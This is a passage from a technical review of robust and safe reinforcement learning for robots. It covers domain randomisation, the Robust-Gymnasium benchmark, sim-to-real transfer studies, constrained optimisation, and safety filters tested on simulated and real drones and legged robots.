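$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\bigl[J_{\xi}(\pi)\bigr]$$

Here ξ is a list of physical parameters, *p*(ξ) is the distribution the training program draws them from, and *J*_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with those parameters. The policy never receives ξ.

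Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) give an idea of typical ranges in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*. To train their robot for mountain-bike trails, they varied friction between 0.5 and 1.2, changed masses by up to 10%, and moved the centre of mass by up to 3 centimetres in each direction. Every 2 to 12 seconds, the simulator also shoved the robot, changing its velocity by up to 0.6 metres a second.

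The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a walking robot trains in two simulators, one with an ordinary floor and one with a slippery floor, and earns these invented scores:

| Policy | Ordinary floor | Slippery floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trot | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Slow walk | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Domain randomisation selects the trot when trained on equal shares of each floor, while the robust method selects the walk. If more than 62.5% of the training floors were slippery, domain randomisation would also select the walk, so its choice depends on a distribution of floors that the designer has to guess.

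Suppose a third simulator has sheet ice, where the trot scores 0 and the walk scores 5. The robust method would then select a policy that stands still and scores 10 in all three simulators, because that policy has the best worst case. The trot would still have the highest average score.

One compromise is to optimise the average over only the worst outcomes. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) does this for a four-legged robot, using the worst quarter of them. In the training simulator, the method learned more slowly at first than PPO, a standard algorithm, but finished with a comparable score.

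Domain randomisation also fails if the ranges are too wide, because much of the training then takes place in simulators that no policy can handle. Curtis and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose body mass could be anything up to 200 kilograms. A policy trained across the full range reached the target score in 1.2% of that range, compared with 8.6% for a policy trained only at the midpoint.

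### What Robust-Gymnasium tests

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, present a benchmark of more than 60 simulated tasks, many of them built on MuJoCo. Researchers can disturb the readings and rewards that reach the learning program, the commands it sends, or the simulated world itself. The disturbances come in four modes:

| Mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The simulator adds random numbers | Noise on every reading |
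| Adversarial | An algorithm chooses the most harmful disturbance within limits | A false reading close to the true one |
| Internal shift | The robot's body changes | A torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5 units |
| External disturbance | The surroundings change | A second robot arm gets in the way |

A disturbance can occur at every step, once per episode or at intervals. It can be present during training or appear only afterwards.

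Gu and colleagues first tested standard algorithms on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. PPO's scores fell quickly as noise in its readings or commands increased, especially when the noise appeared only after training. Soft Actor-Critic also did worse under disturbance.

The robust methods had trouble too. OMPO, a method designed for dynamics that change, scored much lower on a simulated ant when gravity and wind varied, and on a hopping robot when its torso and foot changed length. RSC's scores were steadier than those of two other robust methods, ATLA and DBC, on two robot-arm tasks.

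For the adversarial mode, Gu and colleagues gave a large language model the task, state and reward and had it return a false state. The false states lowered PPO's score on the ant more than uniform random noise did.

These experiments don't show whether robust methods beat standard ones, because Gu and colleagues tested the two groups on different tasks. Two of these researchers had also helped develop RSC, so its lead needs an independent check.

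### Errors that do not average out

In most of these noise experiments, the simulator adds random numbers that average zero. Errors in a real sensor often have more structure, which a simple model can represent:

$$\tilde{s}_t=s_t+b+e_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad e_t=\rho\,e_{t-1}+\eta_t$$

The reading *s̃*ₜ differs from the true value *s*ₜ by a constant bias *b*, a drifting error *e*ₜ and independent noise εₜ. The drifting error is a fraction ρ of its previous value plus a small random change ηₜ. A policy that averages its last 100 readings reduces the independent noise tenfold but leaves the bias unchanged.

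*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) reports such a bias on Laikago, a four-legged robot. Its software estimated the body's velocity partly by adding up accelerometer readings, so small errors accumulated. The robot drifted across the floor when it was meant to step in place, and the researchers had to correct the estimate with an offset while the robot was operating.

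Between tests on 8 and 24 April, the trees along the trail grew new leaves, and the bicycle robot's vision system began to mistake more of the path for impassable ground, an error that lasted for days. The share of the driven path marked this way rose from 3% to 12%. On the lower part of the trail, the median distance travelled fell from 77 metres to 25, although the latter figure comes from only eight runs. Jenelten and colleagues then recorded new footage, retrained the vision system and changed how it filled gaps in its map. Independent noise on each camera image would not have prepared the robot for this, because the new leaves affected every image similarly.

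Errors can also depend on the action. High torque commands can make a battery's voltage drop, so the motors deliver less torque than the policy commanded. Aljalbout and colleagues add that the shortfall varies with the battery's age and temperature.

Researchers could program such errors in Robust-Gymnasium, since its disturbances can depend on the robot's state. One of its tests already includes a bias, because the uniform noise ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and so averages 0.5 rather than zero.

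Some robotics teams include sensor bias in training. *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) draws a bias for each sensor channel at the start of an episode and adds random noise at every step. The resulting policy worked on a Unitree B1 robot on concrete, grass and loose dirt. The test covered the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show whether the bias was necessary.

### Whether randomised training helps a policy work on the machine

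The clearest evidence that robustness in simulation can carry over to a physical system comes from a bicycle robot. Jenelten and colleagues trained policies with and without randomisation, then tested each on 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels, with randomisation switched off. On average, 94% of the robots survived with the policy trained without randomisation, and 89% with its closest randomised counterpart. But on the physical robot, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. With a policy trained with randomisation, the robot rode a trail at an average of 3.26 metres a second.

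Jenelten and colleagues don't say how many times they tried the unrandomised policies on the robot, but the policies failed so completely that a few attempts would have been enough to show this. They removed the simulated sensor noise and the physical variation together, so the comparison can't show which of the two was needed for transfer to the robot.

Xie and colleagues found the opposite on the Laikago robot. They trained policies to trot and to pace (a gait in which both legs on one side swing together) without varying the simulator, and the policies worked on the robot immediately. An earlier team had failed to transfer similar motions to the same model of robot without further adaptation.

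Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their own policies received an estimate of the body's velocity and used soft joints, which pull only gently towards their target angles. When they removed the velocity estimate or made the joints four times as stiff, the policies failed on the robot. Randomising mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay during training did not prevent these failures.

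The two robots differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The bicycle had to keep correcting its balance to stay upright while riding fast over roots and rocks, whereas Laikago walked at no more than about 1.1 metres a second. Xie and colleagues expected simulator inaccuracies to matter more for running and jumping.

They also found that one kind of randomisation, varying the delay during training, worked. Policies trained without delay failed in simulation once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, and the two they tested on the robot handled delays of up to 16. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. The gain therefore carried over almost exactly, although Laikago did not need the extra tolerance, because its own delay was under 4 milliseconds.

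Randomising all four properties also lowered the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres a second, both in simulation and on the real machine. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomising only the properties that the simulator gets significantly wrong. Six years later, Jenelten and colleagues similarly found that varying the strength of the bicycle's motor control brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

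Most other successful deployments add little to this evidence, because teams that randomise their simulators usually don't also test a policy trained without randomisation on the robot. Training scores can't show whether randomisation helps on a real robot either. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), a policy trained with less randomisation learned faster and earned a higher final reward, but only because its task was easier.

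### Whether the best method in simulation is the best on the machine

The Laikago experiments give reason to doubt that robustness in simulation carries over to physical robots. Xie and colleagues increased each perturbation in simulation until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. The table shows these limits, averaged over three policies of each kind.

| Policy | Extra load | Delay | Sideways push | On the robot |
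|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Pace, no velocity estimate, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

A benchmark that tested only delay would have ranked the two randomised designs first, but both failed on the robot. The sideways push predicted the robot results better, since the two designs that worked also withstood the strongest pushes in simulation. A researcher choosing one perturbation in advance could easily have chosen the wrong one.

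The two working designs also ranked differently on the robot. In simulation, the pacing policies carried more than twice as much weight as the trotting ones, but on the robot the pacing policy carried 8 kilograms and the trotting policy 10. Xie and colleagues tested only one policy for each gait on the robot to avoid damaging it, so this reversal may not hold for other training runs.

Curtis and colleagues compared more methods on one robot arm, which had to fit a gear onto a shaft without seeing it. The gear's offset in the gripper was uncertain but stayed roughly the same throughout an attempt, so it acted more like sensor bias than random noise.

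The experiments compared six ways of choosing the training simulators. Two simple methods used only the middle of the range of simulator settings or sampled the whole range equally. The other four adjust the distribution of settings as the policy learns. ADR, which OpenAI used for the robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, starts with narrow ranges and widens them when the policy does well. LSDR and DORAEMON describe the distribution with simple mathematical curves. GoFlow, the new method, uses a neural network that can represent more irregular shapes.

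| Training method | Share of the range solved in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range only | 0.8% | 3 of 10 |
| Whole range equally | 0.0% | 6 of 10 |
| ADR | 0.8% | 5 of 10 |
| LSDR | 0.0% | 5 of 10 |
| DORAEMON | 1.2% | 5 of 10 |
| GoFlow | 3.5% | 9 of 10 |

GoFlow came first both in simulation and on the physical arm, which is the best evidence here for trusting a simulated ranking. Below first place, the two rankings have little in common. The method that samples the whole range equally came second on the arm, although it solved almost none of the range in simulation.

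The simulated shares are low partly because Curtis and colleagues deliberately chose wide ranges. The gear could be off by up to 5 centimetres in two directions and turned by up to 22.5 degrees. On the real arm, they shifted the grip by at most 1 centimetre in one direction, so the physical test was much easier.

Ten attempts per method are also too few to rank most of these methods. If two methods were equally good, the probability of a difference at least as large as 9 successes against 3 would be 2%, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. For 9 against 6, it would be 30%. Telling a 60% success rate from a 90% one would take 29 attempts per method, or 174 insertions for all six.

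*AffordSim* (2026) tested how widely to vary an object's position in training. Its policies learned from simulated demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. A real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, with starting positions that varied within a 10-centimetre window. The best policy, Pi 0.5, succeeded in 10% of attempts after training with no variation, 30% with the same 10-centimetre window, 50% with 20 centimetres, and 40% with 30 centimetres. Training somewhat beyond the expected range may help, but each figure comes from ten attempts, and training on the wider ranges also used more demonstrations.

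None of these hardware comparisons includes a policy trained for the worst case, so they can't show whether such training helps outside a simulator.

The effects of some perturbations are hard to measure on a physical robot. *ADP* (2026) compares four humanoid policies in simulation by the strongest push from which they recover at least 80% of the time. The limit for its new method was 115.5 newton-seconds, about the momentum of a 77-kilogram person walking at 1.5 metres a second. On the real robot, the paper only demonstrates repeated pushes and reports no scores. Xie and colleagues also pushed Laikago without measuring the force, because they had no equipment to apply a set force. Swinging a weight from a marked height would give every policy a similar push, so a comparison like the one in *ADP* could include the physical robot.

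## Whether safety constraints met in simulation hold on hardware

There is little direct evidence that policies that meet safety constraints in simulation also meet them on hardware. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tests learned policies on a real drone, but the large reductions in violations it reports come from simulated training. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves that its method is safe under stated assumptions but tests it only in simulation.

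### What a limit on average cost allows

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c* to the ordinary decision process. The cost may be 1 whenever the machine breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, or it may measure how far the machine goes past the limit. The aim is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

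where *d* is the highest expected cost that the designer will accept. Because the expectation averages over episodes, one terrible episode can hide among many good ones. Suppose a robot arm works beside a person, and the cost is the force of any contact above a safe level. If *d* is 5 newtons per episode and we ignore discounting, a policy that pushes 5 newtons too hard in every episode meets the limit. So does a policy that touches nobody in 99 episodes and hits someone with 500 newtons too much in the hundredth.

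Discounting can also hide late violations. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation after ten seconds counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Some methods leave the cost undiscounted.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At the strongest level, the robot satisfies every constraint at every step. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with at least a set probability. At the weakest level, which includes limits on expected total cost, the method only encourages the robot to stay within its limits. Even at the middle level, a 99.9% probability at each step still allows a robot that acts 50 times a second to break a limit every 20 seconds on average.

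### Penalties with learned weights

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but someone has to choose its size. If the penalty is too small, the policy accepts violations in exchange for more reward. If it is too large, the policy may do little except avoid them. Lagrangian methods adjust the size during training. The policy learns to maximise *J*(π) − λ(*J*_C(π) − *d*), and the program regularly updates the weight λ:

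$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\bigl(\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\bigr)$$

Here *Ĵ*_C is the estimated cost, η sets the size of each adjustment, and "clip" keeps the weight between zero and a maximum. The weight, which penalizes cost, rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The limit holds on a machine only if training found a policy that meets it, the cost estimate is accurate, and the machine faces the same mix of conditions as the simulator. Even then, it holds only on average.

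Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels and set the limit on discomfort to zero. No policy could meet that limit, because an episode could begin with the house already too cold or too warm. In all ten training runs, the penalty weight on discomfort kept rising until it reached its maximum of 100, and the constraint became a large fixed penalty.

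In two-week tests, the two Lagrangian controllers averaged 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours outside the comfort range. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour, so 7.5 could mean half a degree for 15 hours or five degrees for an hour and a half. A conventional controller averaged 59, partly because it had no forecast of when the range would tighten. The learned controllers were clearly better, but they did not keep the house within the comfort range.

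### Filters that correct unsafe actions

A machine can be within all its limits but already unable to avoid breaking one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues limited their real drone to 2 metres a second and a tilt of 0.25 radians (14 degrees). At that tilt, a drone slows by about 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 0.8 metres to stop from full speed. If a safeguard reacted only when the drone reached the edge of its permitted area at full speed, the drone would overshoot by that distance.

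A safety filter avoids this by checking each action before the machine carries it out. It finds the permitted action closest to the one that the policy proposed:

$$a_t^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a-\pi(s_t)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar f(s_t,a)+w\in\Omega\ \text{ for all } w\in\mathcal W$$

The model *f̄* predicts the next state, and 𝒲 contains every prediction error the designer expects. Ω is a set of states from which some controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

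The filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used does this by planning ahead:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a sequence of commands that stays within every limit, allowing for prediction errors, and ends where a simple backup controller can take over.
3. If such a sequence can begin with the proposed action, the action goes to the machine unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest correction that allows such a sequence.
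5. The machine carries out the first command, and the process starts again.

Another type of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast that value can fall. For a wheeled robot approaching a wall, the value could be the distance to the wall in metres. The robot could approach at up to 1 metre a second from 1 metre away, but only 0.1 metres a second from 0.1 metres away.

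These guarantees hold on a machine only if prediction errors always stay inside 𝒲, sensor readings show the machine's true state, the backup controller works, and the calculation finishes before the next command is due. An unmodelled delay could break them because the filter would be predicting from an old state.

### A method with a proof

Predictive filters already come with proofs, but finding a suitable Ω is difficult. Computing it quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and simpler approximations can forbid many safe actions. Yun and colleagues try to solve this problem by learning the backup policy.

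The method starts with a proof that a simple controller can hold the machine close to a steady state, such as a hover. A backup policy then learns to return to that small region as quickly as possible without breaking a limit. The main policy learns its task last, with a filter as its final layer. At every step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and allows only actions that keep a safe return possible. Because the filter checks the path the backup policy would take, nobody has to prove that the policy works everywhere.

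In one test, a simulated drone flies a vertical loop under a 3-metre ceiling. The loop peaks at 3.5 metres, so the drone cannot follow the whole path safely. The table shows the results of 10,000 episodes per method.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Earlier filter with a backup controller | 100% | 1.99 m |
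| Filter with a control barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO, a constrained learning method | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Soft Actor-Critic with a learned penalty weight | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The new method was safe and the most accurate. The large fixed penalty came with no proof but was almost as safe, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres. Its main disadvantage was that the drone followed the path less closely.

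The proof requires an exact model of a machine that always responds the same way to the same command, and the machine must start in a state from which the backup policy can recover. Wind, worn propellers and sensor noise affect a real drone, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. Computing may be another obstacle, because the filter and policy took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a data-centre graphics card, which a small drone could not carry. A computer on the ground could do the work, but sending its commands by radio would add a delay.

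### How safe-control-gym compared control theory with learning

Three years before the real drone flights, researchers at the same Toronto laboratory built *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a simulated benchmark for comparing these approaches. They wanted control engineers, who usually start from equations, and reinforcement learning researchers, who usually start from data, to test their methods on the same problems.

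Safe-control-gym had three simulated systems: a cart-pole, a drone that moved only up and down, and a drone that moved in a vertical plane. Each had to hold a position or follow a path. Researchers could limit the machine's state, such as its position or angle, and the commands sent to it. They could also add noise, sudden pushes, or errors in mass and length. The realworldrl-suite already checked constraints, but safe-control-gym also gave the controller the equations for the machine and its limits, which a predictive filter needs.

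Yuan and colleagues gave GP-MPC, a controller from control theory, a model whose parameters were 150% too high. The controller learned to correct the model from data and used it to plan ahead. On the cart-pole and the two-dimensional drone, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to perform as well as GP-MPC did before it had learned anything. GP-MPC reached its own best performance with a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the model, which was useful despite its errors.

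On the cart-pole, GP-MPC and a learned barrier-function filter needed far fewer examples to reduce constraint violations than PPO with a learned safety layer, although all three did about equally well after training. The drone's assigned path went outside the permitted area. GP-MPC found a compromise that met the limits, but PPO with the safety layer struggled to balance following the path against staying within the limits.

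These results favour methods that use a model, but they come from simple machines with known equations. Yuan and colleagues chose simulation to make the suite easy to use, but acknowledged that tests on real robots would eventually be important. Among the safe learning methods Brunke and colleagues reviewed, those that certify a learned controller, including filters, had the largest share of real-robot experiments, though most tests of these methods were still in simulation.

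### Where the Crazyflie study counted violations

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied whether a policy should train with its safety filter or have the filter added only afterwards. A policy trained without the filter may keep steering toward a limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the machine jerk. They made three changes to training. The filter corrected unsafe actions, the policy lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe path.

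In the first simulated experiments, ordinary training broke a limit in 83% of steps, compared with 0.2% for training with all three changes. The filter made each training step about five times slower, but the policy needed fewer steps to learn.

They then trained policies for a Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, in a simulator that included the drone's own software, with randomised physics and added noise. The real drone flew five times with each of five policy types, tracing a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds on each flight. The flights lasted just over six minutes in total.

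| Training method | Steps with a violation in simulated training | Score on the real drone, out of 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 47.7% | 263.5 |
| Ordinary, penalty for violations | 14.3% | 311.7 |
| With filter, small penalty for corrections | 11.9% | 314.2 |
| With filter, medium penalty | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| With filter, large penalty | 2.7% | 305.5 |

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that their approach reduced violations more than 17-fold compared with the first baseline and five-fold compared with the second. Both ratios come from simulated training, although the figures appear in a table of results for the real experiments. The ratios also depend on using the large penalty. With the small penalty, violations were only slightly less common than under the penalised baseline, and the results varied widely between training runs.

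The flights show that training with the filter can improve performance on a real machine. The best score was 20% higher than the first baseline's but only 1.4% higher than the second's. The setting with the fewest training violations scored slightly below the second baseline. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during the real flights, so the experiment does not show whether the reduction in violations carried over to hardware.

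The filter's guarantee was also weaker on the drone than in theory. The researchers penalized violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so that the filter could always find an answer. They also measured how far the model's predictions differed from the drone's movements. The largest error was 0.1267, but they designed the filter for errors of at most 0.0515, the average plus three standard deviations. They chose the lower figure because the measurements contained many outliers. A larger allowance would have made the filter more cautious, but the smaller one left some of the measured errors outside the guarantee.

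### What a few clean flights can show

Safety is harder to test on hardware than delay or noise because a program that learns from violations has to cause some. The Crazyflie's controller acted 25 times a second. If the unpenalised baseline had trained on the real drone with the same violation rate, it would have broken a limit in about 12 of those 25 steps. Even the best filtered setting would have broken one in about 40 steps a minute. Many of these violations might have been harmless, such as tilting slightly too far, but a larger machine might not survive them.

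Testing a finished policy has the opposite problem, because violations may be too rare to observe. If the true chance of a violation is *p* per flight, the chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with those flights at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a drone completes five independent flights without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate per flight is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A drone that broke a limit in 45% of its flights would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing five without a violation.

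| Clean flights in a row | Highest compatible violation rate | Flying time at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 75 seconds |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7.5 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 75 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12.5 hours |

So even if Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had reported five clean flights per setting, those flights would have been weak evidence of safety. The formula also assumes that the flights are independent and represent normal use. The Crazyflie always started from the same position, so even thousands of clean flights would not have shown what happens when it starts somewhere else.

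Comparing two methods takes even longer. Showing that a method halves the violation rate from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 flights per method, by the standard formula for comparing success rates. Simulation can easily supply that many. Yun and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes without a violation, which puts the violation rate below about 0.03%, but only for their simulated drone.

A proof could replace many of these flights, because engineers could test its assumptions instead. Every control step provides a new measurement of the model's error, so a 15-second Crazyflie flight provides 375. But the largest error in ten minutes of flight is not a reliable bound, because there is an even chance that another ten minutes under the same conditions will contain a larger one. Engineers also need a margin, or a physical reason why the error cannot grow.

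Two other changes would make physical tests more informative. Engineers can record how close the machine came to each limit, which distinguishes a miss by a millimetre from a miss by half a metre. They can also set a virtual limit well inside the real one, so that the machine can cross it repeatedly without hitting anything, and count the crossings. The results may not apply near a real wall, though, because the airflow around a drone changes there.

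### Limiters, staged tests and fallback controllers

A few runs without a violation are weak evidence that a learned policy is safe, so engineers add safeguards that do not depend on the policy. The simplest is an independent limiter, such as the high-current reflex on Javed and colleagues' joystick robot. It needs a sensor reading, a threshold and a safe response. Engineers can test it by triggering it deliberately instead of waiting for the policy to make a rare mistake.

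A fixed limiter has to allow for the worst case. The Crazyflie could move up to 0.95 metres from the centre in each direction, so a limiter that always left 0.8 metres for braking would have to act 15 centimetres from the centre, which would make the figure of eight impossible. A predictive filter can let a slow drone go much closer to the edge, but its guarantee depends on the model. For a machine with plenty of room, the simpler fixed limiter may be better.

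Staged testing reduces the harm a wrong assumption can do. A team can start in simulation, move to a machine with low speed and force limits, and relax those limits as it completes more runs without violations. Loon also tried its learned controller on one balloon before using it on a group. Each stage needs enough runs of its own, because a hundred low-speed flights without a violation do not establish the violation rate at high speed.

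Fallback controllers take over when the policy can no longer continue safely, as the hand-written rules did in the cooling plants. The fallback must work from whatever state the machine is in at that point. Switching to a reliable hover controller does not help if the drone is already too close to a wall to stop, so engineers need to test the moment of handover as well as the fallback itself.

### When a policy relies on its filter

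A policy that trains with a filter can learn to depend on it. In the Crazyflie study, the learning program paired each action the policy proposed with the result of the corrected action the simulated drone carried out. If a dangerous proposal led to a good result after correction, the program treated the proposal as a good choice. The penalty for corrections was meant to discourage this.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect in their first simulated experiments by switching the filter off after training. The highest possible score was 250.

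| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 100 | 202 | 202 |

The highest-scoring setting relied heavily on the filter. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed most of this dependence and lowered the score by only three points, although scores without the filter still varied widely. But every type of policy broke some limits when the filter was off, so a good score did not mean the policy was safe. Yun and colleagues found an even clearer dependence in their trained drone policy, which violated constraints in every episode when they removed the filter.

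Their results also show why a team might accept this. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe, but the drone followed its path 41–45% less accurately than when trained with it.

How often the filter fails determines whether the policy's dependence on it matters. Suppose a policy and a filter each fail in one flight in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together in one flight in 10,000. If the policy is unsafe whenever the filter is off, the combination fails in at least one flight in 100. On hardware, a filter can fail because a sensor drops out or the calculation takes too long, so a machine whose policy relies on its filter also needs a separate limiter or fallback.

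The real Crazyflie scores come from flights with the filter on, so they do not show how much the policies relied on it. A team could measure this by flying the drone in a netted area and letting the filter calculate its corrections without applying them, then recording how many there were and how large. The net would catch the drone if it went off course without a correction.
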